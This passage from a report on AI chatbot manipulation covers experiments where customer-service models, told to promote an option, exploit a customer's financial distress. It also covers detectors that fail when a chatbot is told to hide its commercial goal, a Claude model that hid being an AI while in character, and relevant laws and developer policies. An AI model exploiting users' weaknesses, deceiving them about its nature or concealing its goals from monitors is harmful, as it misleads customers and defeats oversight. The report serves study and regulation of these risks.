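Developers can also make the chatbot safer, so that users have less to watch for. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments more than halved its ability to promote conspiracy theories, but it could still mislead people with true statements.

A model can also refuse to act against the user's interests. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as customer-service assistants in 540 invented situations. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended on its own, then told it to promote the other.

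In one scenario, an airline passenger asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher and said money was extremely tight. Without a sales goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When the researchers told it to promote the voucher, it gave her lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

| Model told to promote an option | Replies that promoted it |
|---|---|
| Three Gemini models | 86.5% to 91.4% |
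| GPT-4.1-mini | 66.9% |
| Nine open models, average | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.3% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 2.1% or less |

Promoting an option isn't always manipulation, so the researchers also compared pairs of customer messages that differed by one sentence, such as "money is extremely tight" and "money is not an issue". Twelve of the 15 models were more likely to exploit the customer's situation when she was distressed or short of money. GPT-5.4-mini was less likely to do so when she was short of money, and in one case it advised her not to buy the seat selection that the company wanted to sell.

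GPT-6.1-sol's result suggests that developers can build assistants that put customers first. The company's goal always conflicted with the model's recommendation in the test, so the test can't show whether GPT-6.1-sol would also refuse to promote a good product. A company that dislikes GPT-6.1-sol's refusals can choose another model, and someone with an open model can train it to stop refusing.

Limits on a chatbot's warmth and memory are meant to reduce attachment and reliance. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, colder chatbots produced less attachment and slightly less reliance, while memory made little difference. These limits may do little to protect people from a well-supported argument. When Boissin and colleagues gave some chatbots a more human-like style, it did not change how far people's beliefs moved.

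### Detecting manipulation automatically

If software could recognise manipulation in a conversation, a regulator or a browser extension could warn people without the company's help. Existing filters missed nearly every romance-baiting conversation that Gressel and colleagues gave them. Jiang and colleagues did better by training small language models to recognise manipulation, using replies from the nine open models in their experiment.

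The best detector could tell replies that exploited a customer's situation from ordinary sales talk 83% of the time when it was given both the customer's message and the reply. Large language models without special training were right at most 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The trained detector also worked on GPT and Gemini models that it had not seen in training. It was less accurate with customers who were distressed or short of money, perhaps because comforting and exploitative sentences use many of the same words.

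A detector that is 83% accurate is less useful when manipulation is rare. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 replies from a bank's chatbot exploit a customer's worries, and the detector is right 83% of the time about both kinds of reply. It would catch about 17 of the 20 but also flag about 167 harmless replies, so roughly nine in ten of its warnings would be wrong. Customers would soon learn to ignore them, but the detector would still be useful to an inspector deciding which conversations to read first.

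To hold the company responsible, the inspector would also have to show that the chatbot was following the company's orders, since models sometimes push an option without being told to. Jiang and colleagues tested detectors for this, using a score that runs from 50% for guessing to 100% for perfect separation. The detectors scored about 94% or more when the company's goal was not hidden. When the company had told the chatbot to hide the goal, they scored 61% on open models and 53% on commercial ones. Training the detectors on a mix of instructions, including orders to hide the goal, raised the score on commercial models to 84%, but a company could always try a way of hiding its goal that the detectors had not seen.

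### Predicting whose mind will change

Detecting manipulative language differs from detecting its effect on people. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) examined the difference with 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each person asked GPT-4o for everyday advice and rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers randomly varied whether the chatbot had a hidden aim, whether that aim was harmful or benign, and whether the chatbot had information about the person.

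They then scored every conversation with existing tests for manipulation, deception and persuasion. Almost none of the scores had a detectable relationship with how much people's beliefs had changed. The exception was a general rating of persuasiveness, which had a correlation of only 0.14. These tests can therefore miss a chatbot that changes people's minds, or flag one that uses plenty of manipulative language but persuades no one. Akbulut and colleagues found a similar gap between how often Gemini used manipulative techniques and how well it persuaded people.

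Shen and colleagues also asked four language models to predict each person's final rating from the conversation and the starting rating. The correlation between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, so at best the predictions accounted for about a fifth of the variation (0.46² ≈ 0.21).

The errors were large, typically 20 points for GPT-4o and 22 for Llama 3.1 70B. Predicting the average change for everybody would give a typical error of about 22 points, because that was the standard deviation of the actual changes. Details of people's personality and background did not consistently improve the predictions. Some of the predictive ability may also have come from the starting rating, because someone who starts at 95 can't rise by more than 5 points.

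These predictions might help a company compare two versions of a chatbot across thousands of conversations, where individual errors partly cancel out, but they are too inaccurate for the company to use in deciding which customer needs a warning. For now, detectors are better suited to identifying interference with someone's reasoning (process harm) than to finding the people who will act on bad advice.

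### What the law requires

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit weaknesses due to someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Akbulut and colleagues note that the ban applies only if the practice causes significant harm or is likely to. The airline assistant arguably exploited the passenger's economic situation, but a loss of $270 might not count as significant harm.

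Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of chatbots to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is already obvious. The EU's 2026 Omnibus changed other deadlines in the Act but not this one. Article 50 doesn't require the chatbot to reveal what it is trying to achieve.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think the EU's rules on political advertising would be a better model. Those rules require advertisements to name their sponsors and to explain any use of personal data to choose an audience. The rules don't cover chatbots, but lawmakers could apply the same approach to them.

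California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots. Operators must say that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide. If an operator knows that a user is a child, the chatbot must also suggest a break at least every three hours. Anyone harmed by an operator's violation can sue. Bots that a business uses only for customer service are exempt.

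China's rules on human-like AI services have been in force since July 2026. The draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 covered services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. Under the draft, providers would have to tell people that they were talking to an AI, suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave a companion without obstruction. The last requirement would address the pressure to stay that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps when users say goodbye.

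| Law | Bank's assistant | Companion app | AI secretly posing as a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 5 | Only if significant harm is likely | Only if significant harm is likely | Only if significant harm is likely |
| EU, Article 50 | Must be clear that it is an AI | Must be clear that it is an AI | Illegal |
| California, SB 243 | Exempt if it only serves customers | Covered | Only if it counts as a companion |
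| China (2025 draft) | Only if it offers emotional interaction | Covered | Only if it offers emotional interaction |

The rules are easiest to enforce against companies that regulators can identify and locate. A fraudster who uses an AI to pose as a lonely stranger is already breaking the law and has no reason to obey a labelling rule.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms hosting chatbots for legitimate businesses could make those businesses register their chatbots' commercial goals. An inspector could then look up a chatbot's goal instead of trying to infer it from the conversation. If the platform also showed the goal to customers, customers would get the kind of disclosure that worked against the campaign chatbot.

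### What developers have promised

The largest developers cover persuasion in different parts of their policies. Google DeepMind treats it as a possible severe risk, and since September 2025 its Frontier Safety Framework has included a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if people could misuse it to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold, and Akbulut and colleagues later published a fuller account of the experiments behind the manipulation results.

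Little was at stake in those experiments, so the company has to judge what a change in an imaginary investment plan implies about large-scale harm. Two careful people could reach different conclusions from the same results.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe dangers. It said persuasion did not meet the framework's criteria, which include harm that is severe (thousands of deaths, for example), measurable, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse.

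Most opinion changes fade within months, which gives that decision some support. But actions are harder to undo, and a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people could do a lot of damage through many small harms.

Anthropic's main commitment is the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. It instructs the model to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, not to exploit psychological weaknesses, and not to deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asks. But written rules don't guarantee behaviour. In the tests by Gressel and colleagues, an older Claude model instructed to stay in character never disclosed that it was an AI.

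The customer-service test shows that these policies are a poor guide to how models behave in everyday use. Google has a formal threshold for manipulation, yet its three models promoted the test company's option in about nine replies out of ten. OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion as a severe risk, yet its GPT-6.1-sol almost never promoted that option. Neither result conflicts with the companies' policies, because talking a passenger into a poor voucher is far below the level of harm that either framework covers.
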